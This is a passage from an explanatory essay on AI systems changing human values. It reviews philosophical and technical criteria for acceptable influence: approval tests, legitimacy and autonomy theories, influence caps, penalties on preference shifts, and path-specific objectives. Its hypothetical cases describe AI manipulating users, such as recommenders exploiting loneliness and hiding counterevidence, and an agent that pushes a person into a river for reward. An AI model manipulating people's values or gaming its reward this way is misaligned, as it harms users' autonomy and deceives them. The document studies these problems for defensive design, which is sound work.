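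To see what it means for Bob, suppose an AI has H steps and shows him conspiracy theories at *k* of them. Natural Bob scores each of those steps at −100 and each of the others at 10, so his total is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

Doing nothing would earn 10H from him. Each act of influence therefore lowers his score by 110 points, so the policy passes only if *k* is zero, which means doing nothing. Influenced Bob would give far more points than natural Bob takes away, but that doesn't help, because the condition doesn't add the two scores together.

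The condition also avoids a problem with scoring by first values. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. He would return to his natural state if the AI did nothing, so natural Bob is reachable and still has a veto. The AI therefore can't keep him a conspiracy theorist just because he was one when its developers first met him.

This condition alone would permit a useless AI, because doing nothing is never worse than itself and so always passes. Carroll and colleagues therefore add an efficiency condition, which says the AI should not follow a passing policy if another passing policy is at least as good by every set of values and better by at least one.

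In their example of the two conditions working together, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or it can do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would prefer whichever career the AI chose once in it, but whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome. Persuading Taylor either way therefore passes, and the efficiency condition rules out doing nothing.

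The condition doesn't eliminate either career, because each has a self who prefers it. In their formulation, the AI may break the tie arbitrarily, though they mention fairer ways of dividing the gains between selves as a subject for further work. Most people would probably want the AI to help Taylor think the decision through rather than pick a career at random and argue for it. The condition doesn't require this, because the selves score outcomes and actions, not whether Taylor made the decision.

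Cases like Taylor's may be rare. For Derek and Diana, as for Bob, only inaction passes. Under this condition, a therapy chatbot could not try to change a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking if his present self would rate the attempt lower than being left alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is often too cautious, and suggest that when only inaction passes, developers might ask whether to build the system.

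Vetoes from people who will never exist make this worse. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who detests vegetables, that version of her counts as reachable and can veto a reminder to buy broccoli, even if the assistant would never change her that way. So the more ways an AI could change people, the less it is allowed to do for them. But nobody can veto inaction, because it is the standard of comparison. Influenced Bob's objection therefore has no effect, even though he scores inaction at −100 at every step.

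The condition is strict, but it doesn't exclude the kind of change in Pettigrew's counterexample. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and actually drinks two. He scores his situation at −1 at first and at −5 once he is anxious, even though he now drinks as much as he originally wanted to.

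Frightening him still passes both conditions, because drinking two units is better than drinking one by every set of values he might hold. His anxiety lowers the scores that his anxious self gives to both policies, so it does not affect the comparison. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, but frightening someone who was only mildly dissatisfied seems a poor way to treat him.

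### Two approvals can share a flaw

Asking twice is most useful when different things could distort the two answers. If the same influence lies behind both, the second adds little. Suppose an assistant spends a year remarking on how little a user's friends appreciate her, then asks whether she would like help caring less about them. She says yes, and a year later she says she is glad. The assistant asked openly and she meant both answers, but its earlier remarks had prepared her to give them.

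As with the prior-self test, we can go back to what she thought before the remarks began, when she would presumably have refused. But if the influence came from a social media feed she used before she had the assistant, the assistant's developers may know nothing about it.

Unambiguous desirability has a similar gap. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, and this time he could not return to his natural state whatever the AI did, even if it did nothing. Natural Bob loses his veto because he is unreachable. Every Bob who can still be reached wants conspiracy theories, so the condition allows the AI to show them to him. Carroll and colleagues note that one could make the condition stricter by adding unreachable values to the list, but somebody would have to decide which ones to add.

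The two approvals may also concern different things. Suppose a man asks his assistant in January to help him worry less about money, meaning that he wants to sleep at night. By December he no longer worries, because he has stopped caring whether he can support his children. If the assistant then asks whether he is glad that he worries less about money, he says yes. He has used the same words to approve of calm in January and indifference in December.

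To avoid this, the assistant would have to describe the change as it turned out and work out whether he would have accepted that description in January. It can't always do this in advance, because sometimes nobody knows how the change will turn out. It could at least record what he said he wanted and why, including the sleepless nights, and show him the record before asking whether this is the change he had in mind.

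A change can also pass the test and harm someone else, even when both approvals are sound and refer to the same thing. Suppose a landlord asks the assistant to help him feel less guilty about evicting families, and he is pleased with the result. The two-time test counts only his approval, so other rules would have to protect the tenants.

### What it forbids

Requiring approval both before and after blocks every good change that either test alone would block. The man who despises his foreign neighbours can still refuse to change, whatever he would think of it later. Likewise, a father who thinks that comforting a crying son is weakness can block any influence that would make him gentler, even if he and his son would both be grateful for it for the rest of their lives.

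Requiring later approval rules out a different group of changes. Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and Cheragh can foresee that she will be dissatisfied with her novel. Under the two-time test, an assistant that expects these regrets must not bring about the change, even if the person wants it and understands the risk. That protects people from disappointment, but it also lets a predicted later self veto ambitions that the present self is entitled to pursue. A friend who refused to encourage Cheragh because she would outgrow her book would seem overprotective.

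The test could drop the requirement of later approval for people who knowingly accept the risk of regret. For them it would then be the same as the prior-self test, and a persuasive assistant might be good at getting people to accept that risk. A narrower exception would apply only when the person asks for the change without prompting and can easily abandon it. Writing meets the second condition, since Cheragh can stop after two chapters, but adopting a child doesn't, since a parent can't simply give the child back.

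An exception for moral improvement is harder to define. Developers might let an assistant override a refusal when the change would make someone kinder, as with the father. They would then have to decide which changes count as improvements, and people who are confident about that can be wrong. The people who make the conspiracy videos Bob watches may sincerely believe they are improving him.

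## Judging how the change came about

The *process test* judges a change in Bob's values by how it came about, without settling whether his new values are better or whether Bob before or after the change should decide. If a system drew Bob in by exploiting his loneliness and hiding whatever contradicted the videos, the change fails the test. It would fail just as clearly if the same methods had made him more generous.

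This test is attractive partly because a person's new values don't alter the facts about how those values arose. Initial Alice and final Alice disagree about fast food, but what the assistant said to her in March is the same for both, and someone else could look it up.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed a standard for acceptable value change. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. An elected government, for instance, can be legitimate and still pass foolish laws.

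Two of her characters acquire the same harmless new value, a love of jazz. Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert that he sleeps through parts of it, but he suspects that his friend hears something in the music that he is missing. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually loves jazz as much as she does. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs on its members. Since both end up loving jazz, someone who objects only to Elsa's change is presumably objecting to how it came about.

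Ammann thinks the main difference between Daniel and Elsa is how far each of them directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen freely to go to the first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to steer the change. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, with some cases unclear.

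Her third character, Finley, is in one of them. A recommender system shows Finley, who has no opinion of jazz, many videos about the joys of jazz. Within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Several things count against this change. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company probably designed the system more to make money than to broaden anyone's taste. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and change course. But nobody drugged or coerced Finley, and the system did much less than the cult to weaken its user's control.

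More facts would help. If Finley once told the app to show less jazz and the videos stopped, the case looks more like Daniel's. If Finley tried three times to cut down and the system found a new way to draw Finley back each time, it looks more like Elsa's. But Finley would still not have chosen to begin, and it is unclear how much that matters, since few people choose what music their parents play at home. Ammann accepts that self-determination doesn't settle everything, and wants to test her account against parenting and education, where children direct little of what happens to them.

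By her standard, Alice's change is illegitimate because she couldn't redirect an influence she didn't know about. Diana's trainer also does wrong if it nudges her after she has refused, even though fitness is good for her. The standard therefore gives no reason to prefer Diana's change to Bob's unless the methods differ. The trainer could instead ask Diana whether she would try the nudges for two weeks and show her how to turn them off. That won't satisfy anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge her even if she says no.

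### Blocking a change can also be wrong

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* also requires that AI systems not prevent legitimate value changes, so an AI can't meet its requirements by keeping everyone's values fixed to avoid causing illegitimate change. Ammann defends this by imagining a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might change their values. Most of us would call that society authoritarian. It subjects people to arbitrary power and takes away some of their control over their lives.

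Ammann also argues that nobody could endorse such obstruction on reflection. Someone who wants to keep their own freedom to change should want the same freedom for others, as Kant's ethics requires. Someone choosing the rules of a society without knowing their place in it, as in Rawls's thought experiment, would protect that freedom too. Her third argument, from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should leave themselves room to discover that they are wrong again.

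These arguments don't show that an assistant wrongs Daniel by never mentioning jazz, since nobody owes him an introduction to every possible interest. But suppose the assistant manages his evenings, learned two years ago that jazz bores him, and declines his friend's invitations without telling him. It has then closed off a change he might have chosen.

Ammann thinks AI systems could do this without anyone intending it, through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value collapse*. When people turn a value into an explicit measure, they pay attention to what the measure covers and notice less of everything else. This makes them less likely to find evidence that the measure left something out. A student who judges her education by her grades may gradually stop noticing whether she is curious about anything.

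In one of Ammann's examples, a company uses AI to screen job applications by its existing criteria. A human reader might have been struck by an unusual applicant and realised that the company should look for something else, but the AI rejects that applicant before anyone can have that thought. In another case, a man called George asks an assistant to suggest a hobby. If it optimises for the tastes he already has, it is unlikely to suggest anything he would have to learn to like.

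This resembles the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues found when an AI serves a person's first values, except that George's assistant never has to push him back towards them. Ammann offers examples rather than measurements, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. She also grants that explicit measures are useful, since without grades it would be hard to compare a student's work in maths and history. A developer could also have the assistant include some unfamiliar hobbies.

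One of Ammann's readers rejects the idea of legitimate value change. On this view, people don't want their deepest values to change, and the values that ought to change are only means to the deeper ones. An AI that preserved the deepest values would then wrong nobody. But the critic concedes that real people are confused about their values and don't clearly separate the deepest from the rest, so an assistant would have to guess. If it guessed badly, it might protect a father's belief that comforting a crying son is weakness, when he had cared all along about raising a boy who could cope.

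### Pursuing a value one only partly grasps

Daniel couldn't fully approve of his change in advance, because he didn't yet know what there was to love about jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls what he did *aspiration*, which is working to acquire a value one only partly grasps.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson to explain why aspiration can look impossible. A person's new values either follow from her old ones or they don't. If a woman takes up exercise because she already values her health, she has only worked out what her old values required. If a new value has no rational connection to the old ones, it came to her by luck or through somebody else's influence. Either way, she hasn't given herself a new value.

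Callard replies that the dilemma assumes the earlier self must set the standard for the later one. On that assumption, the earlier self's authority would have to come from a still earlier self, and so on back to an infant who had no authority to give. In Callard's account, the aspirant instead looks up to the person she is trying to become, and her efforts succeed or fail by that person's standards. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because her present desires still drive what she does, although only her later self can fully judge whether they were on the right track.

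Her reasons for acting are also unusual. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes someone who knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it. Callard's example is a music student, called Jane in Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019). Jane may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, and she can't say exactly what she hopes to get from the class. But unlike her classmate Brad, who only wants a good grade, she would refuse any shortcut to the grade that didn't help her appreciate music. According to Callard, Jane acts on a single reason with two sides, one that appeals to who she is now and one that reflects who she is trying to be.

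Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain this. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier and he noticed pleasures he had overlooked, so the balance of his ordinary reasons shifted. He adds that people rarely understand their goals completely. Jane can simply say that people she respects love music and that she wants to find out why.

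The process test doesn't depend on which of them is right, because both think a person can rationally set out to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully understand. Like a prospective parent, Jane can approve of the attempt beforehand without being able to picture the result. Her inkling of what music offers also gives her some idea of whether the attempt is working.

Callard's account also suggests what kind of help is acceptable. Jane can't leave it to her teacher to appreciate music for her, in the way that a patient who only wants to be cured can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor. She relies on people who already love music, but she relies on them less as she learns. So we could ask whether a user needs an AI less over time. By this measure, a music tutor does well if Jane is choosing her own recordings after a year, and a companion app does badly if its user can't get through an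 evening without it. This is only a rough guide, because people can rely on someone for a long time without being manipulated, as when they sing under the same choirmaster for forty years.

Aspiration alone doesn't distinguish Daniel from Elsa. She, too, may have joined the cult because she sensed there was something in the music. Callard's aspirant can look back and say that this was what she was after all along, and Elsa would probably say the same. To tell Daniel and Elsa apart, we still need to know what happened between the first attraction and the later endorsement.

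### Learning where a value came from

The history of a value is central to John Christman's theory of autonomy, but the person decides whether that history matters. Christman first set out the theory in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes him as holding that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), acknowledged that his focus on desires had been narrow, and his later versions cover values and commitments.

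Those versions also use a different test. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks whether the person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on how she came to have it. Alienation is more than regret. She would want to reject the trait and resist its effects, and would feel constrained by it as if by something outside herself. Suppose a woman recovers a suppressed memory of being tortured by kidnappers, and realizes that she is devoted to revolutionary politics only because of the torture. If this discovery would make her disown her politics, she wasn't autonomous in pursuing them.

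Christman asks whether the person can accept the value once she knows how she came to hold it. She doesn't have to approve of that history. A man can think his parents were too strict and still accept the character that their strictness gave him. This is a different question from whether Alice likes her new diet or whether the assistant behaved properly.

Final Alice might likewise condemn the assistant's method and still not want her old worries back. By Christman's criterion, the new outlook may then be her own, but that doesn't mean the assistant was entitled to give it to her. His theory is about whether a value belongs to the person who holds it, whereas the process test is also about what others may do to her. People can make a value their own even if someone else had no right to instil it.

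Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds the idea of alienation ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, Christman's condition is too weak, because it excludes only people so divided that they can barely present a settled self to others. If milder kinds also count, it becomes about as demanding as the requirement of wholehearted approval that Christman wanted to replace. Alice might feel uneasy on learning where her new values came from without coming close to disowning them, and Christman's theory leaves it unclear whether that unease counts as alienation. Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous unless there is a particular reason for doubt. Proof that a company had trained an assistant to maximise a user's satisfaction could well be such a reason.

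Christman and Ammann also seem to disagree about whether a person must be able to change course, but Ammann's standard applies while a change is under way. Daniel could have stopped in the second week, and that remains true even if he couldn't stop loving jazz twenty years later. According to a review of Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, he doesn't require people to be able to revise their commitments, because that would be unrealistic for the commitments that define them. A mother who couldn't bring herself to abandon her children isn't less autonomous for it.

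### Values that arrive overnight

Alfred Mele argues that how a person came to have their values matters, whether or not the person would mind how it happened. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* describes one of his best-known characters, Sally, who goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, neuroscientists replace her values with those of a murderer called Chuck. The next day she plans a killing and carries it out. Her values and reasoning match Chuck's, yet many people would blame Chuck and not Sally. If they are right, the difference must lie in how the two came to be that way.

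Harry Frankfurt held the opposite view. Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) quotes passages in which Frankfurt says that how a person got a desire makes no difference to her responsibility if she is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits well with the rest of her psychology. This is close to the later-self test, although Frankfurt was writing about blame and praise.

Mele responds with a set of conditions. A person is not morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

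1. For years, until manipulators intervened, her values kept her from even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive.
4. Because of the change, she can't bring herself to act otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulation gave her.

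Similar judgements apply when the new values are good. In a companion case, manipulation suddenly gives Paul the values of a devoted father, and he takes out a loan for his daughter's first year at college. Many people would say he deserves no credit for it.

But not every implanted attitude has this effect. Mele describes Phil, who regularly helps build houses for charity but believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgery changes this belief overnight, and the next morning he builds as usual. Mele expects few readers to deny him credit. A natural explanation is that Phil's own long-standing kindness still moves him, whereas Paul acts on an attitude implanted the night before.

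Some philosophers are unconvinced. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* defends a simple account on which blame depends on the quality of a person's will, with no explicit conditions about her past. On this account, the reversal might reduce Sally's blame, but the intuition that it removes all blame should be explained away. A review of Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* raises a general problem with building definitions on readers' intuitions. People who don't share the intuition about Sally have little reason to accept the conditions.

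This dispute has limited bearing on the process test, because someone who blames Sally for the killing can still condemn the neuroscientists for what they did to her. Mele's conditions also require a sudden, radical change, so they don't cover Alice, whose assistant took months to change her values.

His way of bringing in history is more useful. He requires the absence of a bad history rather than the presence of a good one, partly because he can't rule out an "instant agent" who springs into existence with a complete set of values and no past. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that several theories of autonomy similarly require that a person's past be free of certain kinds of manipulation. In practice, this means we need only a list of methods that spoil a change. We don't need to trace every value to a respectable source, which few people could do for a value such as punctuality.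 Day-by-day delegation instead lists the influences that are allowed.

A common suggestion is that the list should include anything that bypasses a person's control over her own mind. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* mentions the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. The neuroscientists bypassed all of these capacities in Sally, while Daniel used all of them. Persuasion by an AI is harder to classify. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment gave people considerations to think about, so it used their capacity to assess. But these considerations all favoured one side, and people may assess each one fairly without noticing that the others are missing.

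### A bridge with no stopping place

Ammann's standard appears to condemn some changes that hardly anyone would object to. One critic compares them to a hanging bridge where stopping halfway risks injury. The person wants the change and would still approve of it later with fuller knowledge, so it passes the two-time test, but once it has begun she can't safely halt it or correct course.

Parenthood is a familiar example. A couple who find in their daughter's third month that they love her more than their work can't decide to suspend that love, and nobody thinks this makes the love illegitimate.

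Ammann admits the objection has some force. But the critic relies on the approval of an idealised future self, and she doubts that there is only one such self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. She also grants that her standard will rule out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She accepts this loss because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

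That reply works against appeals to a hypothetical self, but the couple actually chose to have a child. A better answer for them is that a person can direct a change without being able to stop it. A walker who has looked at the bridge, knows that she can't stop on it and steps onto it anyway has directed her crossing by choosing it. Since self-determination comes in degrees, a lot of control at the beginning could make up for having little in the middle. It would then be reasonable to demand more at the beginning when the person will have less control later, such as a full description of the change, time to think, and advice from someone with nothing to gain from it.

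This reply brings prior approval back into the process test, along with its problems. The walker may be unable to imagine the other side of the bridge, or someone may have spent years making her want to cross. The reply also covers only changes that nobody could make reversible. An app that helps people care less about status could let them pause it, so the bridge example doesn't justify its developers in leaving out that option.

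### Who reflects on the process?

Suppose we show Bob the records of how he became a conspiracy theorist. The system picked videos that kept him watching and left out anything that might have put him off. Bob reads the records, says he was lucky the system found him, and feels no alienation from his new views. But the process he is judging also shaped the views he judges it with, so Christman's question may be only the later-self test with an added review of the records.

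Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. If we ask whether Bob approves of his values, we can also ask whether he approves of the standards he used to judge them, but the AI system may have shaped those standards as well.

Christman tries to prevent this regress by adding that a person's reflection doesn't count if distorting factors guarantee its result. His examples include drugs, torture, and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. Whether someone drugged Bob doesn't depend on Bob's opinion of it, so the regress can stop there. Gerald Dworkin, who suggested that parents rely on a child's future-oriented consent, included a similar requirement, *procedural independence*, in his theory of autonomy. It requires that the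 influences on a person not make her identification with her values "in some way alien" to her. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some cases meet Dworkin's conditions but still clearly fall short of autonomy.

With a clause of this kind, as with Chwang's condition on children's later consent, the result of the test depends mostly on the clause itself, because we have to judge the influence before we can rely on Bob's reflection. His verdict then matters mainly when it is negative, since he would be rejecting his theories despite everything the system did to him.

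Even a negative verdict can mislead. Christman discusses Jude from Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is plainly in love with his cousin. Jude is still married and had a strict Christian upbringing, so when he reflects on his feelings, he tells himself that he is only concerned for her as a relative. He thereby disowns a feeling that is more truly his than the principles he judges it by.

The version of Christman's theory that Quante quotes helps somewhat, because its test is how the person would reflect "over a variety of conditions". We could ask Bob after a month without the video feed, or while he is staying with a sister who thinks the theories are nonsense. If his answer changes with the setting, the system was probably sustaining his view. If his answer stays the same, the view is more likely to be his own, although a very thorough influence would also persist across settings.

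Ammann's standard may not escape the regress, even though it concerns what Elsa could do rather than what she thinks. A cult might leave its doors unlocked and make sure that nobody wants to go. Elsa could then leave in the sense that nothing would stop her, but not in the sense that she could form the wish to. We therefore have to ask whether she would have left if she'd had a good reason to, for example if the group had started taking her savings. This is much like asking whether Bob's approval would have survived if the change had been bad for him.

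Other people's experience may settle that, though Elsa's own testimony won't. Outsiders can find out whether members ever leave, how the group treats them when they do, and whether those who stay still see their old friends. For an app, they can check whether users who decide to cut down manage to do so. This evidence isn't conclusive, but it doesn't come only from people who approve.

### Who approves the standards?

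Somebody still has to decide that hiding counterevidence is a bad method and that listening closely is a good one. If Bob decides, we again have to ask whether to rely on his judgment from before or after the change. If the developers decide, they can approve their own methods.

Disagreements about method often reflect disagreements about values. One mother wants her son to learn about several religions before he chooses. Another believes that early doubt will keep her son from ever seeing what faith has to offer, and thinks the first mother is depriving her child. Ammann's emphasis on being able to change course suits people who prize independence better than those who prize obedience or loyalty. Christman describes a similar complaint that theories of autonomy favour certain kinds of personality and overrate change and instability. So the process test, which was supposed to let us avoid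 ranking ways of life, isn't neutral between them.

People agree about methods more often than about values. A Catholic and an atheist may never agree on whether a conversion improved someone, but neither wants the other side to drug its converts. Each knows that any method they permit could be used against them, which is roughly Rawls's argument against forced conversion. Similarly, the losers of an election can accept a result they hate because they accept the rules.

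This gives good support to rules against drugs, threats and lies, which people have had centuries to think about, but less to any rule about a system that learns what holds one person's attention. People would probably disagree about Finley's case even if they knew every fact about it, because they have no settled practice to compare it with.

Ammann doesn't claim to have final standards. She expects people to disagree about them and work them out by deliberation. But the people deliberating have also been shaped by their pasts. After twenty years with companion apps, a society might come to think it normal for an app to sulk when its user goes out, and its members would approve of that standard as sincerely as final Alice approves of her diet. Consulting people who don't use the apps, or reading what earlier users wrote, would offer some protection, as a record of her earlier views did for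 Jessica. In both cases, though, the older standards may have been mistaken.

Turning these standards into rules for developers also requires making them explicit, and then value collapse can affect the standards themselves. Suppose a regulator measures self-determination by whether users can quit at any time. A companion app could pass by putting a quit button on every screen, even if a user never presses it because they no longer have any friends to spend an evening with.

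## Limits on influence in AI design, company rules and law

A quit button is easy to check, so a regulator might settle for requiring one. Some AI researchers would rather measure how much the AI changes a person and limit that change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes forecasting how a user's preferences would develop with the AI and under a *baseline*, such as an AI that intervenes as little as possible. The difference between the two forecasts is the AI's influence.

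This proposal, *bounded influence*, limits only how far an AI may move someone. It doesn't require the person's approval at any time, so it is neither a prior-self test nor a later-self test. It is closest to the process test because it applies whatever the new values are, but ten points of change through honest argument count the same as ten points through flattery.

### Capping the drift

In symbols, the gap at step *t* is

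Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline, θₜ is the person's preferences at step *t*, E is the expected value, and d is some measure of distance. There are two caps:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is supposed to limit how fast the person changes.

To see what the caps do, take an invented companion app and score how much its user cares about seeing friends, from 0 to 100. Without the app, the score would stay at 70. The developers set B at 20 and δ_max at 8, and consider four versions of the app:

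| Version | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Largest gap | Total of gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | 68 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 8 | 20 | Passes |
| Slightly faster | 70 | 67 | 64 | 61 | 58 | 12 | 30 | Fails both caps |
| Sudden | 70 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 8 | 32 | Fails the budget |
| Swinging | 70 | 78 | 62 | 70 | 70 | 8 | 16 | Passes |

The cap is meant to limit speed, but as written it limits how far the user is from the baseline at any moment. The swinging version therefore passes even though it moves him 16 points in a single month, while the slightly faster version breaks the cap without ever moving him more than 3 points in a month. To limit speed, the developers would have to cap how much his difference from the baseline changes from one month to the next.

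Because the budget adds up the gap at every step, a lasting change keeps using it up. If the app made the user care one point less about his friends and then left him alone, the total would pass 20 in the twenty-first month. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget therefore forbids any lasting change, even one the user asked for, but it can allow a large temporary one. Letting the budget grow with the length of the period would avoid this.

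Opposite effects can also cancel out, because the formula averages the person's possible preferences before it measures the distance. Suppose the app is equally likely to make the user ten points keener on his friends or ten points less keen. His expected score is still 70, so the measured influence is zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging those distances would give 10.

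### Four more constraints

Under the proposal, the AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints. Besides bounded influence, these are:

- **Inner coherence:** The AI must not cause too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The conflict at each step adds to a running total, which has its own limit.
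- **Reflective endorsement:** At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the preferences they have by then.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The AI must not be expected to increase the factual error in any belief that shapes the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open. This constraint has no formula yet.

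*Constructive Alignment* calls the constraints "meta-preferences", though designers would choose them and the user might not share them.

Reflective endorsement is a later-self test, so Bob's conversion would pass it. But the conversion would fail epistemic integrity, assuming that the conspiracy theories are false, whereas Diana can come to care about fitness without believing anything untrue. The constraints can therefore distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which no scoring rule based only on the numbers in Carroll and colleagues' model could do. Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, though, so a system could use true stories to make Bob care about nothing but money without violating it.

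Inner coherence is easier to abuse. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of a person who works to support their family, but whose long hours undermine that commitment. An AI could reduce the measured conflict either by helping them find a job with shorter hours or by making them care less about their family. The other constraints would have to rule out the second solution.

None of the five constraints requires approval beforehand. They would allow the trainer to influence Diana despite her refusal in January, as long as the influence is small and honest and she is glad of it afterwards. Developers could add her prior consent as a further constraint, which would give them something close to the two-time test with a limit on the size of the change.

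*Constructive Alignment* is a sketch with no experiments. It leaves open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how large the limits should be, and which baseline to use.

### Who picks the baseline?

For teaching, the suggested baseline is a human tutor. Suppose a human tutor would raise a girl's interest in history from 40 to 60. An AI tutor that raises it to 55 has a gap of 5. One that leaves it at 40 has a gap of 20, so the formula counts a failure to inspire her as influence. People who think blocking a legitimate change can be wrong may welcome that result. But a tutor from a strict religious school and one from a progressive school would leave her caring about different things, and an AI that imitated either would look manipulative compared with the other.

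*Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention, though it seems more neutral, doesn't suit people whose lives are already heading towards addiction, discrimination or violence. An AI that stayed close to that baseline would leave them on that course.

A company that picks its own baseline could choose a rival's product. It might argue that without its companion app, a user would spend his evenings on another one and lose his friends anyway. This could well be true, and the measured influence would then be close to zero. But the rival could make the same argument, so the two apps could take up all his evenings while each is measured as having almost no influence on him.

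The same problem arises in economics when someone values a product by the difference it makes compared with a baseline. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) lists the baseline among the choices people should make explicit before they write any formulas, along with the time horizon and a legitimate procedure for deciding. Applying this to AI would at least require a company to publish its baseline and allow someone with no stake in the product to reject it.

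Even an agreed baseline is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how a particular user would have turned out without the app. Experiments can estimate it for groups. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study before the 2018 American elections in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These are average effects, so they don't show how Facebook had affected any one person. The participants also still had friends and relatives who used Facebook, so it probably still influenced them somewhat.

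### Penalties and removed incentives

Comparisons of this kind predate the idea of a cap. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper led by Carroll, describes how to forecast, before release, how a recommender system would change users' preferences. Developers train a model to predict how preferences respond to recommendations, then train the recommender with a penalty for causing changes outside a range of "safe shifts".

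A recommender's safety can be judged by comparing users' preferences with the ones they started with, or with the ones they would have had if the system had recommended things at random. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty kept users' preferences significantly closer to both.

Using the user's starting preferences is like scoring by first values and risks the same lock-in. Random recommendations avoid that risk, but they aren't neutral either. If a third of the videos on a site promote conspiracy theories, about a third of the videos in Bob's random feed will too.

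Unlike a cap, a penalty also lets the system break the limit when the gain is larger than the penalty. If drawing Bob in earns 50 points of engagement and the penalty is 30, the system still gains 20. The developers could raise the penalty, but to set it high enough they would have to know how much engagement a changed Bob might produce.

The method also depends on a model of how people choose, which links their clicks to their preferences. Developers can check whether the model predicts clicks, but they have no independent record of what users care about. The model might predict every video that Bob watches without showing whether he watches out of conviction or boredom.

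Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try instead to remove the system's reason to change people. They illustrate the idea with a simple simulation where a person stands on a path beside a river. The agent can take a long route for a small reward, or push the person into the river and take a short one. An ordinary agent that maximises reward pushes the person in. The researchers score the agent's choices as if the person stayed on the path whatever it did. The agent then gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route.

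In a recommender system, the person's preferences take the place of their position. The developers would score the system as if its videos had no effect on what Bob wants. While Bob is in his natural state, the system gains nothing from the higher scores he would give later if influenced, so it has no incentive to convert him.

This builds a process test into the training, since it concerns whether the system gets its reward through the person's preferences. It doesn't prevent accidents. In one version of the river experiment, the agent occasionally acted at random and sometimes pushed the person in by mistake. The agent then took the short route, because it still responds to the world as it finds it. Similarly, if some harmless-looking videos happened to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the system could then give him what he now wanted.

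The method removes the incentive for good influence as well as bad. An AI tutor trained this way would have no incentive to get a pupil to love history, though the pupil might come to love it as a side effect of good lessons.

### Asking other people which values are wiser

Caps and penalties on influence treat growth and decline in a person's values alike. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tries to distinguish them by asking other people. Its *moral graph* records people's judgements that one value is wiser than another in a given situation.

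To build the graph, a language model interviews people about what matters to them in a difficult case, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion, and summarises each answer on a card. Participants then read about a person who moved from one card's value to another's, and say whether that person became wiser. Each move they agree made the person wiser becomes an arrow on the graph, and the values that the arrows lead to can guide an AI's answers.

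The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. These figures measure approval of the procedure, which people can give whether or not the winning values are wise, but they are encouraging for a method of settling disagreements.

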